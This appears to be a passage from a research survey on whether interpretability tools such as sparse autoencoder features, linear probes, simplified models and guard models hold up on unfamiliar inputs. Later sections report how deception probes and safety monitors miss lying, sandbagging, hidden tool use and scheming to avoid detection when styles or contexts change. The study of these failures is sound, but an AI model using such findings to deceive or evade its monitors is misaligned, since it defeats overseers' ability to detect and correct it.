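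The cause is SAE training, which rewards accurate reconstruction of the network's activations but penalizes the total strength of the features used. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE with one feature for each direction has to switch on both at a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the second feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the sum exactly on its own at a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41.

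This saving exists because every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word beginning with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small artificial system with four features whose true directions they knew. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of examples, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The SAE's version of the more common feature did not activate on examples that contained both, which were a fifth of that feature's occurrences.

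The same thing could happen with trees. If an SAE's training photographs show trees only in leaf, every tree in them is green, just as every "short" begins with S. The SAE can learn a tree feature that includes green and a "green" feature that doesn't activate on trees. Someone who checked the "green" feature on lawns, cars and frogs would find it reliable, then be surprised when it didn't activate on an oak.

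Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained on two other models. It was more common in SAEs that had more features or allowed fewer to be active at once, but adjusting these settings didn't remove it. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one specific feature clearly takes its place.

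Even the list of features depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. One SAE had a feature for words beginning with a small "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L", where a smaller SAE might have had one feature for both. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same activations of the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Connor Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs trained on conversations captured a chat model's signal for refusing harmful requests much better than SAEs trained on general text. A feature that appears in only one run may still respond reliably to something, but its presence in the list is weak evidence that it is one of the network's own categories.

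Newer designs address part of this. In 2025 Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained nested SAEs, in which a small group of features must reconstruct the activations as well as it can without the rest. This favors general features that respond to all their cases, and it reduced absorption while making the reconstruction slightly less accurate. The design does not address the problem of writing a label from a few top examples.

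Karmacharya and colleagues tested how well such labels fit unfamiliar pictures, although they used ordinary SAEs. They used 200 ImageNet photographs, 200 pictures with unfamiliar content and 200 that looked different from the training photographs, for example because they were blurred or otherwise damaged. For each picture, they took the labels of the most active features in each layer and asked GPT-5.5 whether each label could apply. The labels fitted the ImageNet photographs more often than either kind of unfamiliar picture, and the gap was larger in later layers.

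GPT-5.5 had also written the labels, and the prompt told it to reject only those that clearly did not fit, so the true rate of mismatches may be higher. Some of the gap may come from the SAEs' design, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input. A picture unlike anything in training therefore still activates at least 128 features, whether or not any label suits it. Whatever the reason, someone relying on the labels to understand the network's response to an unfamiliar picture would be wrong more often than with a familiar one.

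### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

Besides naming units, researchers sometimes replace part of a network with a simpler version they can understand. If the simplified model gives the same answers as the original, they treat it as an explanation of how the original works. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the two models still agree on unfamiliar inputs.

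They trained small language models on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep, to predict which type should close next. In "{ [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}". The model's first layer computed how deeply nested each position was. The second layer used this depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket, by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position.

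Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers, so using it to predict the original's behavior would have underestimated the original's accuracy.

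The simplified lists seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. In a familiar string, knowing that the right bracket is at an odd depth may be enough to find it, but a new arrangement may have wrong candidates at odd depths too. The finer distinctions account for little of the variation in the training strings, so a method that keeps the largest variation discards them. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might help, but it could still lose an important feature that is only weakly represented.

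Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The original second layer usually gives most of its attention to one earlier bracket and spreads the rest over others. Friedman and colleagues made it attend only to the bracket that received the most attention. This version matched the original on new arrangements, but it did slightly better on strings nested more than ten deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time. So matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar input didn't ensure that the simplification would match it on another.

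The researchers found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention component at a time. Agreement with the original was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one component, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next. All these models were small, so the size of the gap in a modern language model is unknown.

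### Why the case for curve detectors is stronger

Ten units in InceptionV1 have been studied much more closely than most. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that each of these units detects curves facing a particular direction. They split this into several claims: curves themselves cause the response, many kinds of curve do so, the units have no other important trigger, and together they cover every orientation.

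Many of the top examples for one of these units, 3b:379, were clocks, which could easily have led to a different reading. So Cammarata also sampled pictures from the unit's whole range of activation. Without knowing how active the unit had been, he sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and pictures without a curve. The pictures that strongly activated the unit reliably showed curves, and curves facing the wrong way went with strongly negative values.

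Weak activations were harder to interpret. Pictures of curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activity. Many of the remaining pictures contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The researchers found these curves by tracing the activation back to the previous layer and visualising the result, so this evidence depended partly on feature visualisation. Most of the pictures labelled as curves produced little or no activation, which the researchers attributed partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. They did not calculate how many curves the unit misses.

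As a cleaner test, the researchers drew curves of many orientations and radii, some of which raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The drawings contained no clock, so the unit can activate strongly without one. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. To check whether any line at the right angle would produce the same response, they drew pairs of straight lines meeting at a corner. These produced weaker responses, which grew as the corner became rounder. Nobody had made this kind of comparison for the tree units.

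Knowing how a unit responds to drawings still doesn't explain how it will respond to everything else. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues therefore studied the weights that connect the unit to earlier layers in *Curve Circuits* (2021), and found that the network builds curves out of lines and edges. The weights are the same for every input, so this part of the explanation doesn't depend on which pictures the researchers chose. The weights also limit what else could activate the unit, because any trigger has to work through the same connections.

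The researchers then used what they had learned to set the weights of an artificial network by hand, instead of training it on pictures. Its curve units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the original units across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the mechanism they described is enough to produce the behaviour. They could not have built such a network from a mistaken interpretation based on clocks.

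The replica's agreement on drawn curves doesn't prove that it would agree on photographs, as Friedman and colleagues' simplified models show. Barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could also shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations, which we would not predict from the label "curve".

Curve detectors are also an unusually easy case. They are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace their connections back to the image. They can also draw nearly every simple curve by varying its orientation and radius, but no comparably short list of properties would generate every tree.

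## Does a probe trained to find a concept respond to that concept?

Researchers choose a concept, such as horses, before they train a probe to find it. The label "horse" is easy to believe because it records what they wanted the probe to detect, whereas a unit's name comes from what people notice about its responses after training. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, observe that researchers often scrutinise directions that an algorithm found without labels, but rarely question the ones they trained for a concept they chose.

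### Fitting a probe

A linear probe computes the score v·z + b, where z is the list of activations that a picture produces in some layer, v is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. The probe labels the picture "horse" if the score is positive. Training adjusts v and b to reduce the logistic loss and leaves the network unchanged.

A network produces far more activations than researchers have examples to train a probe on. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied a late layer of ResNet-50, which has 100,352 activations for a standard-size picture (2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid). They trained each probe on 50 pictures with a concept and 50 without. A probe with over 100,000 weights and only 100 pictures to classify could almost certainly get them all right even if the labels were random. The researchers tried 148 kinds of object, and every probe classified all its training pictures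 correctly.

Probes with different directions can therefore fit the same examples perfectly. Suppose a layer has two activations, greenness and branching, as in the earlier tree calculation. A leafy tree produces 3 and 1, and a brick wall produces −3 and −1. The weights (1, 0) separate the two pictures by greenness, and (0, 1) separate them by branches. The weights (1, −2) also separate them, even though branches lower the tree score. A bare tree produces −3 and 1, so the three probes give it scores of −3, 1 and −5, and only the second, with its positive score, classifies it as a tree.

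Ordinary gradient descent tends to find the direction with the widest gap between the two groups. In this example, that is the direction the tree calculation gave when the training pictures included no leafless trees, so the probe rejects the bare tree. Other training procedures can produce quite different weights. The width of the gap depends only on the training pictures, so gradient descent favours the intended concept only if the concept separates those pictures by a wider gap than its cues do.

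### A horse probe that never saw a horse

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from such cues. For horses, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. From more pictures without horses, they collected 50 that the probe wrongly classified as containing horses, which might show empty pastures, stables or cows. They trained another probe to separate these 50 mistakes from the original 50 pictures without horses. They then tested both probes on the same 200 new pictures, half of which contained horses.

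Averaged over all 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time. The probes trained on mistakes were right 74% of the time, although none of their training pictures contained the concept. Guessing would give 50%.

The directions of an ordinary probe and its counterpart were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and two random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular. Probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

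This shows that a probe can recognise a concept fairly accurately without seeing an example of it. An accuracy of 81% is therefore weak evidence that the ordinary probe responds to horses. But the experiment doesn't prove that the ordinary probe ignores horses, or that most of its correct answers depend on pasture. The ordinary probe selected the counterpart's training pictures, so the two probes were bound to be somewhat similar. If the mistakes included cows and donkeys, the counterpart could also have learned to respond to legs and brown coats, which are part of a horse's appearance, not its surroundings.

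Another of the researchers' tests is more favourable to ordinary probes. They calculated how ResNet-50's scores for different categories would change if its activations moved slightly in the direction of the "dog" probe. The scores for dog breeds would rise about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for most other categories. The direction is therefore related to dogs, even if it also encodes lawns and leads.

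### Checking more than accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three further measurements. One is accuracy on hard examples, which they created by replacing the background of each test picture with a random picture that didn't contain the concept, so a horse might stand in a kitchen. Another is the share of the evidence for "horse" that comes from the part of the picture the horse occupies. The probe's score is a sum over the 49 cells of the grid, so they could add up the positive contributions inside the horse's outline and divide by the total.

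They also compared several ways of training a probe. One method uses outlines of the objects and fits the weights so that each cell's contribution indicates whether the object is in that cell. Any of the methods can also ignore position by giving each channel the same weight everywhere in the picture, which reduces the number of weights from 100,352 to 2,048.

| Type of probe | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Share of evidence on the object |
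|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of the two, ignoring position | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

An ordinary probe did only slightly better than guessing on the new backgrounds. Training on outlines helped there but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, so choosing a probe by its accuracy on ordinary pictures would have meant rejecting the one that held up best on the new backgrounds. Ignoring position improved accuracy on both. The "building" probes had often relied on the upper corners of the picture, probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene, and ignoring position mostly fixed this too.

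ResNet-50 itself may contribute to the low scores with new backgrounds. The experiments with pasted objects showed that it depends on backgrounds, so its activations for a horse in a kitchen may contain less information about the horse. The share of evidence is also hard to judge without knowing the object's size. If a horse fills 16% of the picture, a probe that spread its evidence evenly over the picture would score 16%.

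The remaining measurement, augmentation robustness, concerns changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour or adding noise. If such a change moves the activations by Δz, and v has length 1, the robustness is

R = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

R is 1 if the change never moves the activations along the probe's direction. All the probes scored above 0.9. But a random direction, which detects nothing, would score above 0.99, because nearly every change is almost perpendicular to it. A high R is therefore useful only if the probe has also passed the other tests.

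Larger training sets made the ordinary probes more accurate on both kinds of picture, but did not help probes that use the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one horse on a beach hardly changes the average, whereas an ordinary probe can adjust its weights to fit that picture.

### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

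Researchers also train probes on language models to try to catch a model that is lying or helping with something dangerous. They usually report AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random deceptive answer than to a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) trained such probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model. In one dataset, the model answered factual questions under an instruction either to be honest or to lie. In another, it played characters who deceive. The third, which is closest to a test of truthfulness, contained answers that contradicted what the model seemed to believe.

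Every probe scored at least 0.98 on new examples from its own dataset. On the other datasets, the scores ranged from 0.147 to 0.874. Only six of these 24 scores were above 0.7, and five of the six belonged to probes trained on role-play. The lowest score, 0.147, is far worse than guessing. It came from the largest model, where a probe trained on instructed lies rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the deceptive one in about 85% of pairs from the third dataset.

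Kumar found part of the explanation in the training data. For 29–41% of the factual questions, the model answered correctly even though it was instructed to lie. The probe separated these correct answers from honest ones as well as it separated real lies from honest ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in both cases. It was therefore detecting the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than whether the answer was false. Interpreting it as a lie detector was already wrong on familiar inputs, but the probe still scored well because the labels also counted these correct answers as lies.

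Kumar also told the models to answer in unusual styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. For the largest model, the probe's average AUROC over eight styles fell to 0.485. A new probe, trained on the original data and four of the styles, scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the probes failed because their training data were too narrow.

That conclusion is only partly right, because the new probe also used a different layer. On the same four styles, a probe trained only on the original data scored 0.485 at the old layer and 0.921 at the new one. Adding the extra styles then raised the score to 0.983, so most of the improvement came from changing the layer. Both layers had given nearly perfect results on the original data, so there was no reason to choose the better one based on those results.

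Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* whether a better direction was available. They trained a probe on role-play with Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. The probe scored 0.874 on an insider-trading dataset in which the model confirms a deception, 0.706 on another insider-trading dataset in which it writes a report, and 0.606 on a dataset about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly.

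They then found the 100 directions, called principal components, along which the role-play activations varied most. Probes trained directly on the three new datasets using only these components scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained the necessary information. Yoo and Skapars then searched for the components that worked best on each new dataset, but still learned the probe's weights from role-play. Using only 8 to 15 components raised the score to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging.

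A direction that transfers therefore existed, but finding it had required labels from the new datasets. Using only the components that the role-play probe relied on most did not improve transfer over the full probe. Yoo and Skapars then tried choosing components by their meaning. They showed a language model the eight examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. A probe using the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the best selection. On sandbagging it scored 0.662, closing only 25% of the gap.

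This is modest evidence that descriptions drawn from extreme examples can be useful, despite their weaknesses as a guide to single units. The descriptions only had to separate contrasts that might matter elsewhere from ones tied to the role-play scenarios, not predict every response. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the descriptions correctly identify what the components encode, and their results come from one model and one training set.

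### Do interpretable features make better probes?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer another way to keep probes from relying on cues, because a probe that uses only a few features, each with a clear meaning, might be less likely to rely on small accidents of its training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mostly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two groups of examples.

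For eight of the tasks, the researchers also had unfamiliar test data, such as translations, altered names or deliberately difficult sentences. The SAE-based probes often did worse than ordinary ones on these data. One task was to recognise whether a text contained the phrase "living room". An SAE feature described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature responded most strongly in English and not at all in French, so its description had omitted its dependence on language.

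Removing features whose descriptions seemed irrelevant improved the score by only 0.024 on the task about living rooms and 0.052 on a task about logical relations between sentences, much less than the drop on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that irrelevant features weren't the main problem. Even the relevant features didn't respond to all the cases their descriptions covered, much like the absorbed features in Gemma 2 2B.

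SAE features revealed that, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Because of this difference, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with a score of 0.82. But the ordinary probe also responded most to punctuation when the researchers ran it on other text, so they could have found the difference without an SAE.

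One result favoured the SAE. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the labels disagreed with the majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote much more often than an ordinary probe trained on the labels did. A detector that fits its training labels less closely may reproduce fewer of their errors.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison on harmful requests in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tested the probes on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and SAE-based probes did worse. Partly because of this, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

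*False Sense of Security*, also from 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion about ordinary probes, finding that those trained to detect malicious inputs fail to generalize. The study used a language model to reword instructions without changing their meaning, which helps distinguish a probe that responds to harmful content from one that responds to a style of instruction. The two findings are compatible if new jailbreaks changed the text around a harmful request but left the probe's trigger in place. Success on one collection of new prompts therefore doesn't establish that a probe detects harmful intent in general.

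### Guard models and unfamiliar failures

Besides probes, developers use guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar dangers because their makers have already trained them on so many kinds of danger. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, 2026).

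They set each model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations the model caught. A guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but on average only 38.8% of unfamiliar ones.

Feng and colleagues then added two OOD detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is rather than how unsafe. One measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance between the conversation's activations z and those of safe training conversations:

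D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the average of the training activations and Σ describes how they vary together. Dividing by the variation means that a given change counts for more in a direction where the training activations hardly vary. The researchers added the OOD score to the guard model's score, giving it as much weight as they could without reducing recall on familiar unsafe conversations.

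| Failure missing from training | Guard model alone | With both OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
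| **Average** | **38.8%** | **45.7%** |

Results varied greatly around the average. The guard model caught most attempts to control the user, which presumably resemble the harmful conversations in its training data, but almost no deception about tools. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so a tool call was a cue for safety. The OOD detectors hardly helped with these cases, because averaging over a long conversation masks a few unusual words.

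OOD detectors also flag harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own, but it flagged 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis detector. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering average recall on the seven failures. This is an easy fix for a developer who notices the problem, but harmful Swahili conversations would then also look more familiar to the detector, so catching them would depend more on the guard model.

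Larger models and more varied training data helped somewhat. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and the best OOD detection did at least as well as one with 32 billion parameters and no OOD detection. The researchers also trained a guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. When the seventh was scheming or hidden tool use, this model did much better than several models each trained on one of the six, even when a conversation counted as caught if any of those models flagged it. For most of the other failures there was little difference, so more varied training data didn't reliably produce a general detector of misconduct.

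### Where probes transfer well

*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained on one family of language models also works on other families, on new languages and on new ways of eliciting a lie. The researchers first converted the activations of different models into a common form, since the models don't share the same units. Prompts that asked for lies averaged 72.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) and honest prompts averaged 42.8, so the probe could have relied on length. When the researchers added neutral filler to the honest prompts to match the lengths, the probe still transferred between languages.

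This rules out length as the trigger, but the probe could still be responding to the request to lie, which translation preserves. Kumar's probes responded to such requests whether or not the model then lied, and they failed on deception that arose in other ways. Good transfer to new data supports interpreting a probe as a deception detector only if those data separate deception from the instruction that produced it.

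In the successful cases, whatever triggered the probe was still present in the new data. Sometimes that may have been the intended concept, and sometimes a cue that happened to remain. Researchers can make a probe more likely to respond to the concept by varying the cues independently of it during training. Kumar did this for tone by adding styles, although the gain was smaller than it first appeared.

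In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of pictures that were identical except for one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present, so the background couldn't serve as a cue. In every model studied, probes could detect whether an object was present, from the middle of the part that processes images through to the final layer, but they generally couldn't detect which way it was facing. Detection was also much worse for more distant objects. The study doesn't establish that probes trained in the simulator would work on photographs of real streets.

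When a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe may fail even if its training pictures were perfectly chosen. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes can then fail on combinations of concepts that the training data left out. The two units that separated cats, cars and bicycles are an example. Subtracting one unit's activation from the other's gives a linear probe for cats, but it fails when a cat is beside a bicycle. If there are no more concepts than dimensions and each concept has its own independent direction, a linear probe can separate them in every combination, although training still has to find that probe.

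A probe can also respond to the right concept without predicting what the model will do. Theodoridis and colleagues found cases where a probe could read the correct answer from a model's activations but the model answered wrongly. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a similar separation in Gemma 2 2B by tracing which internal features contributed to a probe's score and which to the model's next word. When they removed the features that contributed only to a probe for toxic language, its average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the next word never changed. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's score almost the same. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

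## Can a look inside a model predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

A few research groups have tested this by examining a model's internals, predicting what it would do on a new kind of input, and checking whether they were right. Such a prediction is useful only if it is more accurate than one made without looking inside, for example from how the model was trained or from its earlier answers. The results are mixed, partly because the groups predicted different things.

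### Two rules for a string of brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fitted every training string. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. A string is true under each rule if it meets these conditions:

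- **Counting rule:** o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting rule:** o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The rules disagree about the string "())(()":

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so it is true under the counting rule. But it is false under the nesting rule, because the third character is a closing bracket with no opening bracket to match, which brings the running difference to −1. The training data contained no strings like this, since half of the training strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither.

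All 270 models correctly labelled at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kinds. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings that satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Sixty-six models labelled all of them true, as the counting rule requires. Only 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, as the nesting rule requires, and many fell in between.

Another 18 models, all with a single layer, followed neither rule and instead labelled a new string true if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the rest of the network overrides it only on familiar strings. Like the copies of BERT, the models in this study were equally accurate on familiar inputs but differed greatly on new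 ones.

### Attention heads that track nesting

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which give each position in the input a weight and combine information from different positions. These models produce their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights each head assigned from that marker. They looked for heads whose weights separated positions where o(j) − c(j) is negative from all other positions. In the example, such a head would give position 3 either the highest weight or the lowest. They called a head hierarchical if its weights separated the two kinds of position in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

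A model with such a head seems to track nesting, which suggests that it will apply the nesting rule to new strings. This prediction worked well for the 180 models with two or three layers, where 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled more than half of the new strings false. But only 68% of the models that labelled most new strings false had such a head, so the absence of one was a weaker clue.

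Li and colleagues compared this forecast with one made without looking inside the model, using only the number of layers and heads and the weight decay, a training setting that discourages large weights. They also tried five simple attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and how far along the string the attention was centred. The table gives the AUROC for models that weren't used to fit the forecasts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

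| Basis of the forecast | Training settings like those already studied | New combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models trained with familiar settings, those settings predicted behaviour on unfamiliar inputs better than the heads did. The heads became useful when the settings were new. The five statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical head, and using them doesn't require understanding what a head is doing.

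### A pattern that can suppress the rule it predicts

Hierarchical heads were mainly of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to the negative positions. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends at a negative position, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. In "())(()", which ends at 0, a sign-matching head would give the least weight to position 3, the only negative position. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type and 9% had only the violation-detecting type. Most of the others had both.

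To see whether the models needed these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less closely on the new strings, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. The sign-matching heads had therefore been interfering with the rule, even though they indicated that the model had learned it. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are either a by-product of learning the rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings.

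However, they found this interference when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they used behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have seen, ablating either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. One reason may be that heads can change roles. On the new strings, 25% of the heads that had been sign-matching instead gave consistently more weight to the negative positions. A description of such a head based on familiar strings would have been wrong on new ones, even if it led to the right prediction about the model.

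Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between its effects on familiar and new strings was 0.24. A researcher who ran this ablation only on familiar strings could therefore conclude that the heads' attention patterns hardly mattered, even though the model depended on them on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

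### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. As in the earlier study of this task, the rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and the rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary produced the same questions from familiar sentences but different questions from the new ones. The models differed in little more than their random seeds, so it was impossible to tell from their training settings which rule each had learned.

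This time, the researchers looked for a head that gave the main clause's auxiliary more than 20% of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those 59 mostly used the main-clause rule on new sentences. They made up 85% of all the models that mostly used the rule, so about 53 of the 79 did. Always guessing the main-clause rule would therefore have been right for about 67% of the models, and checking for the head would have raised this only to about 72%.

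Ablating these heads changed the results on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppressing heads in the bracket models as proof that suppression can happen, without claiming that it is common.

They also point out that both tasks are artificial, that the competing rules were known in advance, and that the analysis needed many trained models. Individual heads may matter less in larger networks. Someone examining a single large model would also have to work out which rules it might be following before looking for signs of them.

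### Checking whether a model still uses the same method

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's individual answers would be correct. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They assumed that a model that solves familiar questions by a certain method will probably get a new question right if it is still using that method.

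One task was to find the name that occurs only once in a text such as "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to". Earlier research had suggested that models do this by computing an intermediate variable, namely whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues searched for the directions in the network's activations that carry this variable. Let z₁ and z₂ be the activations for two texts, and let P keep only the part of an activation that lies along the candidate directions. They replaced z₁ with

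z₁ − Pz₁ + Pz₂

and adjusted the directions until the answer to the first text changed in the way that the variable's value in the second text implied.

The researchers could then test a new question with a method called counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model answers "Anna", which implies that the variable has the value "first". The researchers copy the part of the activation that carries the variable into the model's processing of several texts it has already handled correctly, such as one about Carla and David. If the model now names the first person in each text, the variable is working as expected, and they predict that "Anna" is correct. If the answers are inconsistent, they predict a mistake. The score can be the share of texts for which the model gives the expected answer.

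Value probing, which needs less compute, trains a classifier to recognise the variable's possible values in familiar examples. Its score for a new question is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They used five tasks and changed each in two ways that made the model less accurate without changing what it had to do. Half of the test questions were ones the model got right. The table gives the AUROC for five of the ten changes, using the best version of each score.

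| Task | Change | Model's confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a price is within a range | Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Find the name that occurs once | Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Name the country a city is in | Worked examples all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
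| Avoid identifying passages from *Harry Potter* | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. But with longer passages from *Harry Potter*, one version of it scored 0.860, while one version of the confidence score reached 0.931.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation grew as the questions became harder for the model. In the task about cities, the model's accuracy was 89% with worked examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 with the Vietnam examples to 0.739 with the Suriname examples, while counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries tested.

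Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in its method as well as in the activations it uses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of causal features. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on several parts of the network. Their average scores over the ten changes were 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 at the end of the prompt and 0.68 on activations outside the causal variables. Causal features therefore helped on average, but less than one might conclude from the table. When the researchers reworded the task about names, the probe on activations outside the causal variable scored higher (0.749) than the probe on the causal variable (0.665).

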